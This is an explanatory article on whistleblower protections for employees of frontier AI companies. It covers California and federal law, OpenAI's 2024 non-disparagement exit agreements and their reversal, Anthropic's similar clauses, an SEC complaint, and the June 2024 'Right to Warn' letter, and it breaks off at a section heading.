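# Whistleblower Protections for Employees of Frontier AI Companies

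## What whistleblower protection means and what AI staff lacked before 2025

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers from punishing whistleblowers, workers who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Such punishment, called retaliation, can be dismissal, demotion, a threat or some other harm. Since 2024, American legislators have debated how far these laws should cover employees of frontier AI companies, the few firms (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

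Whistleblower laws protect employees who report their employer's lawbreaking to the authorities. If the employer could fire them for it, other employees would keep quiet. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, justifies these laws on the grounds that the public's interest in enforcing its laws outweighs some of the employer's freedom to choose whom it employs. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) adds a reason specific to the AI industry. Often only the people who built a model know enough to see what is dangerous about it, and the United States had required almost no other sources of information, such as outside audits or safety tests before release. The paper cites the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, which has paid more than $2.2 billion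 to whistleblowers since 2012. The comparison is limited because, under the SEC's (2011) rules, an award depends on information about a violation of securities law that leads to successful enforcement, and in 2024 AI developers had very few safety laws to violate.

Alignment pessimists and moderates both want stronger whistleblower protection, though they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Pessimists think advanced AI will probably be very hard to keep under human control, and they often expect companies to hide signs of danger. Moderates take the risk seriously but think ordinary oversight and steady technical work can probably manage it. Many people in the field hold views in between.

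### The parts of a whistleblower law

Whistleblower statutes vary, and two that look alike can give opposite results for the same employee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of a later California law, compares statutes by who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what they can win. In court, what the whistleblower must believe and the burden of proof matter just as much.

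Lawyers call the group of people a law protects its "personal scope". Some laws cover only employees, while others also cover contractors. This difference matters in AI because companies often hire outsiders for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

Material scope is the subject matter that a whistleblower's report must concern to be protected. Many statutes cover only violations of law, but Illinois also protects an employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", even if the employer has not broken any rule.

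The reporting channel is the person or body that receives the report, such as a manager, a government office or a journalist. A law may protect a letter sent to a regulator but not the same letter published in a newspaper. A report is a protected disclosure when the statute covers the whistleblower, the subject and the channel, and the whistleblower holds the required belief.

Whistleblowers seldom know all the facts, so these laws do not usually require the report to be true. A "good faith" standard requires only that the employee honestly believed what she reported. "Reasonable cause to believe" is stricter, because it also requires that a reasonable person who knew the same facts could have reached the same conclusion. An employee with a sincere but baseless fear meets only the good-faith standard. LawAI nevertheless describes reasonable cause as generally favourable to whistleblowers,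 since it protects employees who make honest and reasonable mistakes.

Many claims are won or lost on who must prove what. Employers rarely give a report as the reason for a dismissal, and instead cite poor performance or a reorganisation. Under the framework the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), an employer need only offer a legitimate reason, and the employee must then show that it is a pretext. California's rule is more favourable to employees. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.6*, the employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report contributed to the employer's action against her. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for independent reasons even if she had not made the report. It was not settled which framework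 applied until January 2022, when the California Supreme Court chose the state's own in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide to the state's employment law, says the ruling makes such claims harder for employers to defend against.

Finally, whistleblower laws provide remedies: reinstatement, lost wages, damages and a penalty on the employer. A few federal programmes, including the SEC's, also pay whistleblowers rewards.

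### The law that applied in 2024

Employment in the United States is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for almost any reason or none, unless a contract or law forbids it. Whistleblower protections are exceptions to this rule, and an employee who fits none of the exceptions has no claim, even if she made her report in the public interest.

Congress has written its exceptions one industry or one kind of misconduct at a time. Railroad workers and food processing workers each have their own statute. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for stronger laws, says federal law clearly protects people in nuclear energy and aviation but gives no protection to an employee who identifies a dangerous AI system. AI staff could use the general statutes, such as the one that protects complaints about workplace safety, but no federal law addressed their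 industry.

That left state law, which for most of them meant the law of California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters. California Labor Code section 1102.5 offers strong but limited protection. Under the text FindLaw publishes, an employer may not retaliate against an employee who gives information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. This applies even if reporting such things is part of her job, as it often is for safety staff. An employer also may not retaliate against someone it suspects is about to report, punish an employee for refusing to take part in an illegal act, or adopt a policy that prevents reports. In all cases, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation.

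An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can get her job back with lost wages. The court may award her attorney's fees, and the employer can owe her a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. That penalty is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so any deterrent must come from damages, a court order, or the publicity of a trial. *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, gives a general limit of one year from the retaliatory act to file an administrative complaint with that office.

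Section 1102.5 also does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what AI staff work on could meet this definition.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 offers some help there. It added an immunity to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions, under which stealing trade secrets can lead to ten years in prison. Nobody can be held civilly or criminally liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also applies to secrets disclosed in a court filing under seal. It covers contractors and consultants, whom section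 1102.5 does not protect. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with a worker about confidential information, and an employer that fails to do so cannot later collect punitive damages or legal fees from that worker.

SEC Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (eCFR), prohibits any action to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced a settlement with Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company that had required certain departing employees to waive any whistleblower award. The agreements did not forbid employees to talk to the SEC, but the SEC treated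 the waiver itself as an impediment. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Practical Law's *Expert Q&A* explains that only the SEC, not an employee, may bring an action under the rule. A separate part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, protects employees from retaliation for reporting information about possible securities violations.

### An engineer and a skipped test

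Suppose an engineer works for a frontier AI company in San Francisco in the autumn of 2024. The company usually tests new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon, though no law requires it to. With a rival about to launch, managers skip the test and release the model. They publish nothing about the test, so they make no false statement. The engineer finds out and tells her manager, who does nothing. She then writes to the state Attorney General, and a week later the company fires her.

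Under the at-will rule the company needs no reason, so she must find an exception.

Her claim under section 1102.5 fails on material scope, because she reported a danger and the statute covers violations of law. The other elements favour her: she is an employee, her manager and the Attorney General are both protected channels, and a dismissal one week after the letter would be strong evidence that the letter was a contributing factor. She might still have had a claim if she had reasonably but wrongly believed that some regulation required the test. Oddly, expertise therefore weakens her position, since a specialist would know that no such regulation existed. A written company policy promising the test would not help her either, because a breach of company policy is not in itself a breach of law. LawAI argued to the expert group then advising California's governor that protection for reports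 of public danger should not depend on a breach of company policy either.

California protects some reports of danger, but not the kind an employee would make about an untested AI model. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the notice that the California Labor Commissioner's Office provides for employers to post, includes reports of "unsafe working conditions or work practices" in the employee's own employment or workplace. The people at risk from an untested model are outside that workplace.

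In many states, she could sue under common law if her dismissal violated a clearly established public policy, which sometimes includes public safety. But LawAI warns that even with a lawyer's help, it is often hard to predict whether a court will agree. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes existing common-law protection, like the statutes, as generally limited to reports of legal violations. She could make her argument only after losing her job, so the possibility of suing would be a poor basis for deciding whether to take that risk.

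The securities rules do not protect her here, because a company that skips a voluntary test and tells investors nothing about testing has not committed a securities violation. If executives had told investors that the company tested every model, she could have reported a possible fraud to the SEC, and the company could not have used her confidentiality agreement to stop her. But her report would have been about the false statement, with the danger as background.

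Like section 1102.5, the trade secrets immunity applies only when an employee suspects a violation of law, so it does not cover her. If her letter described the model or the test in enough detail to reveal a secret, the company could sue her as well as dismiss her. Even if she had a violation to report, the immunity would only shield her from liability under trade secret law and would not stop her employer from firing her.

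Whistleblower protection depended heavily on where an employee worked and in what trade. Statutes protected federal employees who reported a substantial and specific danger and railroad workers who reported a hazardous safety condition. New York's Labor Law section 740 also protected employees in that state.

Bullock and Arnold test the same gap with a harder case, a hypothetical company that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, and misrepresents the test results in public. Even then, they doubt that an employee who told the government in confidence would have any recourse if fired. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since false statements to the public can break consumer-protection law and section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe in a violation. But they are right that law trails new technology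 by years. Their example is Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts were still settling the legality of its successors in 2005.

### Secrecy agreements and the companies' interest

Contracts can also deter the engineer from speaking out. Technology companies commonly require staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal confidential information. Some add non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. American courts generally hold adults to the contracts they sign. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of a lawsuit can silence even an employee who would probably win.

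These contracts also cover much more than trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders draws on his time as an OpenAI employee to distinguish trade secrets from confidential information. He uses "trade secret" to mean information that would help another organisation replicate a system, while confidential information can be any nonpublic fact about the company, including what people say in meetings. The fact that managers skipped a safety test would not help a competitor build the model, but it is still confidential, and the engineer has promised not to disclose it.

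Companies still have good reasons to keep some information secret. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could hire away one employee and obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, without paying for the research. This would discourage investment in new research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability might also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it. These risks are good reasons to restrict what employees may tell the press or a rival, but much weaker reasons to restrict a confidential letter to a government office, which is all the engineer wrote. LawAI suggests that a secure official channel would address part of the industry's concern. No law in 2024 required companies to write their agreements that narrowly, and the exit agreements OpenAI gave departing staff went much further than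 protecting its secrets required.

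## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. They also had to keep the promise secret. Kelsey Piper (2024) made this public in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, a report for the news site Vox. Within a week OpenAI had apologised and begun to release people from the promise.

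### How the contracts worked

OpenAI employees often got most of their expected pay in equity units that vested, or became theirs, on a schedule. Piper explained in her second report for Vox that startup staff tend to treat vested equity like salary already paid and do not expect a company to ask for it back.

Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's staff equity, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue an employer over anything that happened during the job. The release OpenAI sent to departing employees also contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Employees could therefore work there for years knowing, at most, that they would have to sign some kind of release, and learn its terms only after resigning.

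*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses of the exit agreement. Employees who signed agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Unlike defamation, a derogatory statement can be true, so the clause could cover accurate criticism. Employees also agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so they could not explain their silence to a journalist or a friend. An employee who broke either promise would owe OpenAI all the damages it might incur, with no upper limit.

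It is unclear how broadly a court would have read these terms. The LessWrong post originally claimed that another clause, on interference with OpenAI's business relationships, banned anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause was meant only to stop people from stealing those relationships, and the post now includes a note of his objection.

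The bargain was also odd under contract law. A contract normally needs consideration, meaning each side must give the other something of value. Employers who want a non-disparagement clause usually offer severance pay, which the employee can turn down to keep her freedom to speak. The only consideration OpenAI offered was equity the employee had already earned. An OpenAI representative told one departing employee that the company was "just doing things by the book", but Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

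Besides threatening to cancel equity, OpenAI could also pressure former employees by preventing them from selling it. Shares in a private company are not traded on a stock market, so employees can usually sell them only in a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part, and also let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that he could lose his units and instead told him that he would not be eligible for future tender offers, which meant he would keep the units but might never be able to sell them.

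### What a departing employee stood to lose

An employee who signed the exit agreement gave up the right to criticise OpenAI for the rest of her life, and the right to disclose that restriction. She also took on a liability that could in principle bankrupt her. If she refused to sign, she risked losing equity that could be worth millions of dollars.

Departing employees often had to choose quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, even though the incorporation documents allowed 60. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a reminder that not signing "could impact your equity". The deadline left employees very little time to find a lawyer who understood both employment law and an unusual equity plan.

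Staff who refused to sign were also still bound by the confidentiality agreements they had signed when they joined. Suppose the engineer who found out about the skipped safety test had resigned from OpenAI and refused to sign. She still could not have told the public about the test, and could only have criticised the company using facts that were already public, for example by arguing that its published safety plans were inadequate.

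Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, refused anyway. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans. Time magazine later reported that the equity at stake was worth about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion about having funders compensate him, Kokotajlo guessed that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it.

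### May 2024

In mid-May, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had jointly led the company's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. Leike's initial announcement read only "I resigned", and outsiders wondered why almost nobody who left OpenAI explained why they had left.

Piper's first report, on 17 May, described the exit agreement, which she had seen, including its lifelong ban on criticism, its secrecy and its threat to vested equity. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

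Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, but said its exit documents should never have contained a provision about cancelling it. He wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. He said staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

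Piper published a second report, with copies of the documents, on 22 May. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep her units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman's signature was on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023. In a message to staff, Kwon said the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his responsibility.

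Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman knew about the clauses. The signatures are not enough to show this, because chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and Altman had not signed the exit letters. But ignorance is a weaker excuse for the executives whose names were on the letters, which stated the condition in one plain sentence. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused but did not directly answer the question.

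Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May.

### The release message and the doubts about it

In the message, OpenAI told each recipient that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed. CNBC, which saw the message, reported that OpenAI also promised not to enforce any non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms the person had agreed to. (A non-solicitation clause bars a former employee from recruiting former colleagues or taking customers.) In a public statement, the company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner.

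OpenAI made one exception, for people whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. The exception makes some sense, since otherwise OpenAI would have stayed bound while the other person was released. But people negotiate mutual clauses, and those with the bargaining power to get one were probably senior, so the exception may have covered some of the people with the most to disclose.

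It was also unclear who had received the message. CNBC described it as addressed to each former employee, while Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* put the number of people who might have signed at over 500, only five of whom had publicly reported being released. Several of the others worked on AI policy or safety evaluations, some of them for governments. The post's title refers to the "warrant canary", a company's notice that it has received no secret government order for customer data, which it takes down if one arrives. The idea was that if everyone who was free to criticise OpenAI said so, silence would suggest that the others were still bound.

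These numbers are weak evidence that OpenAI left people out. The 500 came from an incomplete list of former staff, not a list of signatories, and three people came off the post's list of those in policy and evaluation jobs after reporting that they had never signed. People who had received a release also had a reason not to mention it. One commenter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to announce his release but noticed that he had also promised never to reveal that the agreement existed. He asked the company's human resources department for permission and got it, but others might have said nothing.

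OpenAI also sent different texts to different people. In one version, quoted in the same discussion, OpenAI said it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement as a whole. Another version released its recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, which on a strict reading left the secrecy clause in place. Beth Barnes, who leads research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, said she did not know what legal force an email from OpenAI had, because her agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both parties.

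OpenAI also promised nothing about tender offers in the message. When Vox asked whether it would exclude critics from future sales, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. This did not quite answer the question, which was about what former employees had signed or said, not where they went to work next.

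### The complaint to the SEC

In July the dispute shifted to whether OpenAI's contracts had broken the law. One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC, and on 1 July their representatives wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, asking for swift and aggressive enforcement. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took concerns to federal regulators.

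This complaint differs from the one former staff made in May because it concerns reports to the government rather than public criticism. It falls under Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on impeding reports to its staff. As in the Monolith case, the wording of the contracts could be enough to violate the rule, so the whistleblowers did not have to show that OpenAI had punished anyone. The Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, as saying that OpenAI's practices appeared to chill whistleblowers' right to speak up and receive compensation.

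Grassley had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade, mostly in matters unrelated to AI. After his staff had spoken to OpenAI's twice in July, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking him to answer three questions by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many requests employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had permitted each disclosure. Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced over the same period, and how they had ended.

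The question about requests is the most revealing of these, because an employee who must ask her employer's permission to talk to a regulator has in effect told her employer that she is a whistleblower. If OpenAI did require such requests, very few people would have made them. Grassley also tied the contracts to a specific danger, citing a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, to meet a date the company had set for itself.

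No outcome of the complaint is publicly known, and the allegation that OpenAI's agreements were illegal remains unproven. The lack of a known outcome is little evidence for or against the complaint, because the SEC does not usually confirm or deny an investigation and may close one without announcing it.

### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used secret non-disparagement agreements. After a LessWrong user alleged this, Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that he had signed one and published its text. Each party promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the agreement's terms and existence confidential.

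Anthropic replied that it had never tied such an agreement to vested equity. It said it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had come to see that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. It added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that it would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them, although Nanda's explicitly prohibited him from doing so.

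His agreement with Anthropic was still much milder than OpenAI's. He received a cash payment for signing and had no equity to lose. The clause explicitly exempted protected disclosures under British employment law and reports to the authorities of crimes or regulatory breaches. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement to him and negotiate changes. When he asked to be released from it, the company released him fully. He then said that he was broadly a fan of Anthropic but had some concerns about its willingness to push AI capabilities forward.

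But Nanda also wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely, and had not seriously considered declining the money. An employer can therefore obtain silence without threats, by offering money to someone who has no criticism in mind when he leaves. Companies have a reason to make the offer, since a former employee may give a one-sided account of a dismissal and the company cannot correct it without revealing private facts about other people. Keeping the agreement secret is much harder to justify, because readers who do not know that a former employee took money not to criticise the company cannot discount his silence and may take it for approval.

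### Why a threat that OpenAI never carried out still mattered

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, including that of people who had not signed the exit agreement. No one has produced a counterexample, but the threat of cancellation could still have influenced departing employees.

A former employee with $2 million in vested units who saw only a 5% chance that OpenAI would take them back would face an expected loss of $100,000 from publishing a critical essay. Most people would not pay that much to publish an essay, particularly if they doubted it would change anything. If everyone made the same calculation, everyone would keep quiet and the company would have nobody to punish. A record of no cancellations would therefore result either if OpenAI would never have taken back equity or if its threat always worked. Kokotajlo's refusal does not settle which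 was true, because he had resigned in April and his 60 days had not run out when the company dropped the threat.

OpenAI also had good reason not to sue a former employee or cancel their equity. Either step would have brought a legally doubtful clause before a judge and made public an agreement that depended on secrecy.

The best evidence against this account comes from Barnes, who had signed the agreement. She wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had sold all her equity the year before, and it had almost certainly never occurred to her that OpenAI could take it back. She had also assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Her lawyers later told her that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. If the clause influenced her at all, she thought, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word, so that AI companies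 would trust her with confidential information.

Barnes thought that many researchers, including herself, felt unable to criticise AI companies openly, but she blamed other pressures. Confidentiality agreements already covered anything they had seen at work. Companies could also retaliate informally, by becoming less keen to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there. And many researchers wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. Barnes is only one person, and she no longer had equity at risk, so her experience may differ from that of someone with $2 million in unsold units. But if she is right, OpenAI's release message removed one of the smaller obstacles. The "Right to Warn" letter, which Kokotajlo and other current and former AI company staff published in June 2024, accordingly asked for much more than an end to non-disparagement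 clauses.

The affair persuaded people who agreed on little else about AI. Alignment pessimists had long suspected that AI companies would hide bad news, and OpenAI had hidden even the contract that kept people quiet. Moderates could object to an employer withholding earned pay to secure silence without sharing that suspicion or believing that AI was especially dangerous. The facts were also unusually hard to dispute, because the evidence was signed documents rather than the forecasts usually at issue in arguments about AI risk, and OpenAI itself had conceded that the provision should never have existed.

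In the LessWrong discussions, several participants defended ordinary non-disclosure agreements. One would have supported contracts that stop researchers from spreading insights about how to make AI more capable, but opposed contracts that forbid criticism of AI companies, especially when those contracts come as a surprise.

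## The Right to Warn letter, June 2024

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI wrote to its former staff, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff criticise them in public and report dangers anonymously. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who made confidential information public after other ways of raising concerns had failed. This last request caused most of the argument that followed.

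Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

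Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, advised the group without charge. He had approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story on the exit agreements, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he represented 15 former OpenAI employees and was examining "every legal option", including a lawsuit. Seven former OpenAI employees signed the letter, so if his count is right, at least eight of his clients did not sign, even anonymously.

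The signatories had different motives. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it. Ziegler, who organised the letter with him, had not feared speaking up inside OpenAI when he worked there from 2018 to 2021. O'Brien's Associated Press article *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* reported that Ziegler was less interested in "scolding OpenAI" than in better oversight of all the companies. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi quotes Nanda as saying that he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers and signed partly to show that the demand was not only about OpenAI.

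### The argument for a right to warn

The letter begins with risks that AI companies themselves acknowledge, ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. The signatories hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could help to reduce these risks. But AI companies have a lot of non-public information about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The signatories wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

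The signatories also did not expect companies to volunteer this information. Companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the signatories did not think "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change this. OpenAI had the best-known such structure, a nonprofit board that controlled a commercial company. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit, he returned after five days, and most of the board left.

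That leaves the employees, who know about the risks and might be willing to talk. But their confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the company, which may be the source of the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law would not help them much either, because many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. For the same reason, it failed the engineer who reported the skipped safety test. Hilton gave the similar example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities, which he thought well drafted and thorough. If managers gave the testing team too little time to follow it, staff might be able to tell only the company, and the public would have no good way to find out.

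The signatories did not trust companies to share information voluntarily, yet they asked the same companies for voluntary promises. A promise not to retaliate is at least easier to check than a promise to be open, because employees who suffer retaliation usually know about it and have reason to complain. Saunders also described the principles as a guide to the direction laws and company policies should take. In September, he asked a Senate subcommittee for legal protections and a clear point of contact for insiders (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

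Other critics thought the letter lacked substance. Platformer noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times story published alongside the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. *The Open Letter*, a commentary from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, objected that the signatories had written about their contracts instead of warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control.

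Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements may explain the letter's lack of detail, though a group with nothing to reveal could offer the same explanation. But the request for a right to warn does not depend on any particular scandal. Lessig compared the right to fire alarms, which schools install before they have a fire.

### The four principles

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. The principle responded directly to OpenAI's exit agreements. Saunders explained in his commentary on the letter that the principle covers personal opinions and public facts, so it would not permit disclosure of confidential information. It applies only to criticism about risk, so a company could still forbid former staff to criticise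 its pay or managers.

Under the second principle, which deals with confidential information, companies would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders wanted all three to receive each report at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest would see it. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and may keep an embarrassing report quiet. The independent organisation would have to protect the company's secrets, but it could announce that it had received several reports and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue.

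Even a well-built system cannot always keep a whistleblower anonymous. If only four people knew that managers had skipped a test, a report about the test would narrow the search to those four.

The third principle would also let employees raise risk-related concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information. Under that distinction, an employee could reveal, for example, that managers openly say in meetings that they do not care whether their AI makes fair decisions.

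Saunders also wanted companies to encourage criticism, for example by inviting staff to post every month about how safety work was going, "warts and all". A company would break the principle if it quietly reprimanded employees for negative posts, or fired one for writing a paper that criticized the AI industry using only public information. But he did not think employees should use the posts to complain about their managers.

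### Going public as a last resort

The fourth principle is that companies should not retaliate against staff who publish risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". Saunders read this as covering all confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process like the one in the second principle, employees should use it first. Until then, they "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

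This gives companies a reason to build such a process, since staff at a company without one may go straight to a newspaper. Saunders thought nobody should need the public route if the other processes were fair and responsive. In his example, a company's policy gives it 30 days to respond to a concern. An employee, Eve, waits, hears nothing, then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. In a second version, Eve ignores a working anonymous process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property, which Saunders considered an abuse. European Union law already had a comparable fallback for whistleblowers whose reports got no proper response.

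The case is easy if the company stays silent for thirty days. It is harder if the company replies on the twenty-ninth day that its experts looked into the matter and disagree with Eve. She might see this as a brush-off, while her managers might see it as an honest answer. Neither the letter nor Saunders's commentary assigns anyone to decide who is right. The independent organisation would be the natural choice, but the signatories did not propose giving it that power.

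OpenAI had a dispute over an internal report shortly before the letter. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported for the news site The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what either was accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview on the day the letter appeared. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him months later, it told him he would have received only a warning if not for the memo. The alleged leak was a planning document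 he had sent to outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI considered a line in it about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 sensitive, but Aschenbrenner said this timeline was already public.

According to NDTV, OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised internally and with the board were not the reason for his dismissal. Outsiders cannot settle this, because the main evidence is his account of private conversations. If he is right, reporting to the board did not protect him and may have led to his dismissal. OpenAI, if its account is correct, had no independent body that could have confirmed it to other staff. The dispute over the planning document also shows why it matters that the company usually decides what counts as confidential.

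### The objection that the letter licensed leaks

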